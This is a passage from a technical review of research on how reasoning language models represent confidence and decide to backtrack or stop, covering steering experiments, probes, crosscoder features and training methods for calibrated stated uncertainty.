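The confidence direction changed both backtracking and the rating. The commitment direction changed backtracking about as much but barely affected the rating. The increases in the rating understate the difference between the two directions, because many proposals already had ratings near 9. When the rating started low, the confidence direction typically raised it by more than 2 points and the commitment direction by less than 1.

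The two directions are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028 in the layers around the best steering position. The asymmetry would arise in a simple model where the hidden state contains two independent numbers $a$ and $b$, the rating depends only on $a$, and the chance of backtracking falls as $a + b$ rises. Increasing $a$ would then change both the rating and the chance of backtracking, while increasing $b$ would change only the chance of backtracking.

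Cheng and colleagues also tested whether position in the trace or prediction of the next word could explain their results. Choosing high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions removed 83% of the difference in position but left 89% of the effect on backtracking. They built a separate direction from the probability of a backtracking word. It changed backtracking more than the confidence direction did but had little effect on the rating, so the confidence direction doesn't merely detect the next word.

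### What the directions show without steering

If the confidence direction matters in ordinary traces, hidden states should lie further along it at the proposals where the model stops. The researchers tested this on 500 proposals per model by calculating $h \cdot d$, the projection of the hidden state onto the direction. About half of the proposals were final ones. The table gives rank correlations with whether the model stopped, for which the maximum possible value is about 0.87:

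| Signal | OLMo-3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, all traces | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Elicited confidence, all traces | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Projection, wrong traces | 0.36 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Elicited confidence, wrong traces | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

In traces that ended in a wrong answer, elicited confidence barely predicted whether the model would stop, but the projection still predicted this fairly well in OLMo-3 and Qwen3.

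The projection predicts commitment even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular. This is possible because a cosine compares lengths, while a correlation depends on how consistent a difference is. If final proposals differ from earlier ones by 1 unit along the confidence direction and 35 units in other directions, the cosine is only about 0.03, but that 1 unit can still separate the groups well if hidden states vary little along the confidence direction.

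In the distilled model, the projection didn't predict stopping at all, though it correlated with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46). The researchers point out that OLMo-3 and Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning and the distilled model didn't, so this training may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping, but three models are too few to tell. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, after writing that they have spent a lot of time and will go with their current answer.

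### Steering compared with rewriting the proposal

Cheng and colleagues next compared steering with changing the text. They chose proposals after which the model had written a backtracking word, and tried to make it stop there. They replaced the proposal with a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", added such a sentence after it, or steered at its last token. They also tried adding the neutral sentence "So the answer is X". The table gives changes in percentage points, with the range over the three models:

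| Change | Backtracking word comes next | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with a confident sentence | −6 to +1 | +3 to +15 |
| Add a neutral sentence | −11 to +6 | +6 to +24 |
| Add a confident sentence | −31 to −3 | +16 to +44 |
| Steer with $\alpha = 1$ | −71 to −48 | +11 to +26 |

Steering was much better at preventing a backtracking word, but adding a confident sentence was better at making the model stop. In Qwen3 and the distilled model, a neutral sentence repeating the answer produced more than half of the effect on stopping, so repetition matters as well as sounding sure.

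In the last row, steering removed most of the backtracking words, but the model usually kept reasoning for at least another 128 tokens. The absence of words like "wait" therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has settled on an answer.

The researchers tried hedges such as "Perhaps the answer is X" to make the model continue past a final proposal. Replacing the proposal with a hedge lowered the share of traces that ended within 256 tokens by 16 to 18 points. Adding a hedge after the proposal lowered the share by 19 points in OLMo-3 but by only 4 or 5 in the other models. Strong steering had the largest effect, lowering the share by 28 points in Qwen3, for example.

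### More reconsideration, similar accuracy

In a longer test, Cheng and colleagues steered at every token after a proposal until the model finished. The changes in tokens and proposals below are for starting points in the middle of a trace, while the changes in accuracy (in percentage points) include final proposals:

| Model | $\alpha$ | Tokens | Further proposals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
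| OLMo-3 | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| R1-Distill | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3 | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

Accuracy changed little partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it close to its original level. Stronger steering could greatly reduce accuracy, as when Qwen3's fell by 41 points at $\alpha = -0.5$.

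Still, thousands of extra tokens of reconsideration brought no clear benefit. After wrong proposals on problems the model had solved in at least one attempt, 16% to 17% of the continuations ended with the right answer without steering, and 18% to 19% did with lowered confidence. But with lowered confidence, the models also abandoned slightly more right answers, 9% to 13% instead of 7% to 12%. These differences come from 40 to 68 proposals per model and could easily be due to chance.

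Steering can also start at the beginning of the trace, before anyone knows where the proposals will be. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this shortened traces by 8% to 20% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Starting after 5,000 tokens left accuracy about the same but shortened traces by only 3% to 10%.

The wording changed too, at least in the published examples. On one AIME problem, OLMo-3 without steering proposed 107 and then suggested the answer might be smaller. When steering raised its confidence, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and would go with it. This fits better with the view that expressed doubt partly reflects an internal state than with the view that it is only a learned style, as long as the steering resembles something that happens in ordinary traces.

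### Internal features that come before "wait"

Other researchers have started from the word "wait" and looked for its causes in the hidden states. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained a *crosscoder*, a network that rewrites the hidden states of this model and its base model as combinations of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature $f_j$, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if the feature were set to zero:

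$$m_j = P(\text{wait}) - P(\text{wait} \mid f_j = 0)$$

The researchers then examined the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Strengthening the features that raised it often produced little more than "WaitWait...". The features that lowered it had more varied effects when the researchers steered the model's response to a single question. Some made the model start again or wrap up, and others made it express uncertainty even though they made "wait" less likely.

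On 100 MATH-500 problems, steering with three of the features that lowered the probability of "wait" left accuracy at 79% to 84%, compared with 81% originally, but made the traces 21% to 39% longer. The only feature from the other group tested on these problems reduced accuracy to 61%.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether training on reasoning traces creates the internal signal for backtracking or uses an existing one. They had the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, read traces written by R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took the difference between the base model's average hidden state 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking and its overall average.

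This direction came from the base model, but adding it made only the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The same calculation on the reasoning model's hidden states gave a similar direction (cosine about 0.74), which also had no effect on the base model. The base model apparently represents something that tends to come before backtracking, and fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to it by backtracking. This fits well with Kou and colleagues' finding that models mostly pick up "wait" from reasoning traces, since a model could learn the word there and attach it to a signal it already has.

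The direction doesn't simply raise the score of the word "wait", but nobody knows what it represents. It could be surprise or the end of a step as easily as doubt.

### Why steering doesn't prove natural use

Steering strongly along a direction can change a model's output even if that direction plays no part in ordinary traces. Suppose a hidden number $a$ normally lies between −1 and 1, and later layers make backtracking less likely in proportion to $\max(0, a - 10)$. Changes within this normal range have no effect on backtracking. But if a researcher raises $a$ to 20, the model backtracks less, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that $a$ influences backtracking in ordinary traces.

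Ward and colleagues' results support this concern. Their steering direction was present almost everywhere in unsteered traces and didn't clearly correlate with backtracking. Adding random noise to the hidden states also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, so some of the effect of steering could be a reaction to disturbed hidden states.

The distilled model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments is a similar case. Steering with the confidence direction changed backtracking more in this model than in the other two, but the position of its unsteered activations along that direction didn't predict when it would stop.

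The evidence for natural use is better for OLMo-3 and Qwen3, because the projection predicted stopping without any steering. The direction also shortened traces at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical hidden state. Even together, these results leave some doubt, since something else could drive both the projection and the decision to stop. A more direct test would set every proposal's projection to the average and check whether the model still stops and backtracks in the same places. Cheng and colleagues leave the question of natural use to later work.

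### Stated confidence, wording and accuracy

These results don't show whether the confidence direction contains information about correctness. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared directions for accuracy and stated confidence in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that weren't trained to reason at length. They trained one linear probe to predict accuracy, the share of 50 attempts at a question that were correct, and another to predict the model's confidence rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 in every layer.

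This doesn't mean that accuracy and stated confidence are unrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance between two probe readings is

$$\text{cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2,$$

which can be large for perpendicular $w_1$ and $w_2$ when different parts of the hidden state vary together. The method also matters. When Miao and Ungar used differences in means instead of probe weights, the cosine reached +0.26.

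That value comes from prompts that asked only for a rating. When the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and argue that solving the problem disrupts the confidence signal. But their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they say they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The wording of the prompt is therefore a more likely cause of the reversal than the reasoning.

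They also used steering to correct the ratings. A probe estimated the model's accuracy on each question, and they chose the steering strength that would produce a matching rating. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that steering can control the rating precisely. But the better calibration comes from the probe, and showing the user the probe's estimate might have worked as well.

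The doubt a model expresses seems to have its own direction in the model's activations. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave short factual questions to three chat models of similar size. They computed the direction as the difference between the mean activations for questions answered with much expressed doubt and those answered with little. Adding the direction made the answers more hesitant, and a direction from one dataset also worked on two others.

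The uncertainty the models expressed was only loosely related to how much their repeated answers differed in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, three sets of factual questions. Ji and colleagues therefore steered the expressed uncertainty to match the variation among answers, which reduced confident wrong answers by about 30% on average.

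Much of that reduction came from refusals. In the published averages for Llama, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% of responses to 22.3%, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and the remaining 3.4% of responses were wrong but now hedged.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the studies compared different pairs of quantities. Miao and Ungar compared stated confidence with accuracy, Ji and colleagues compared wording with disagreement among answers, and Cheng and colleagues compared stated confidence with stopping. A model's stated confidence could be closely tied to its readiness to stop but only weakly to being right, as Kumaran found for ratings and abstention. Cheng and colleagues could test this on their existing data by checking whether the projection also predicts correctness. Repeating the other two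 studies on large reasoning models would also help.

### Training the model to state the probe's estimate

Hidden states can contain a better estimate of correctness than the model's own rating, as the earlier probe results showed for some models. If the problem lies mainly in how the model reports this estimate, training should be able to fix it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested this with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B on factual questions:

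1. They trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right from the hidden state just before the answer.
2. The reasoning model answered TriviaQA questions 20 times each, and the probe scored every trace.
3. A program replaced the confidence numbers in each trace with the probe's score, leaving all the other words alone.
4. Another language model rated whether the wording still fitted the new number, and the researchers kept only traces that fitted well.
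5. They fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these traces.

In one trace, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85. The program changed this to 66 and kept the phrase "I'm not 100% sure".

The table gives the average results for Qwen3-14B on three other sets of factual questions:

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
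|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on traces with the original numbers | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Trained on the share of right answers per question | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's scores | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the average probe score per question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Recalibration removed only half of the calibration error, so scaling was not the only problem with the original ratings. Training on the probe's scores reduced the error much more and also improved the ranking of answers. It also worked better than training on the share of correct answers, even though that share was a more accurate label for the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend on information the model already represents.

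This is good evidence that the gap lies partly in the report. It doesn't prove that the original model had the estimate and failed to state it, because fine-tuning could also have taught the new model to recognize which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The probe was much better at recognizing those kinds of question than at choosing among answers to one question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. Training on the probe's scores also couldn't fix some errors found in a separate multiple-choice test. When the model gave the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67.

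The method also does little to change hedges, the main subject of these studies. It changes the numbers in a trace, but affects the hedges only by selecting traces whose wording already fits. According to Xi and colleagues, Cacioli (2026) also trained models on a probe's scores, but focused more on ranking than on calibration.

### Training a marker for doubt inside the trace

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained the expression of doubt directly with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the model stated its confidence $p$ after answering and received

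$$R = 2p - p^2 \text{ if the answer is right}, \quad R = -p^2 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Since $2p - p^2 = 1 - (1-p)^2$, this is the ordinary reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that always stated a confidence of 0.358 would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, so training must have done more than lower every rating.

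In a second experiment, the model could write a special marker for uncertainty at any point in its reasoning:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, its average reward is $5q - 2(1-q) = 7q - 2$ without the marker and $3.5q$ with it. The marker therefore raises the average reward when $q$ is below $2/3.5$, or about 57%, provided that writing it doesn't change the answer. An ordinary "maybe" has no such threshold under the usual reward.

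Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers whose traces contained the marker rose from 38% to 59%. The first marker could appear at any stage of the response, not only at the end.

Accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably mostly because of better formatting rather than better reasoning. The untrained model gave its answer in the required format only 58.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% after training. Among responses in the right format, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

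Guo and colleagues then used the marker to help decide when the model should look something up, with a probe making the final decision. On a separate development set, this method sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%) to retrieval. The reported precision of 83% implies that it also sent about 116 right answers. Among responses that contained the marker, hidden states near its first appearance still helped predict which answers would be wrong, so the marker doesn't express everything the model represents about its own errors.
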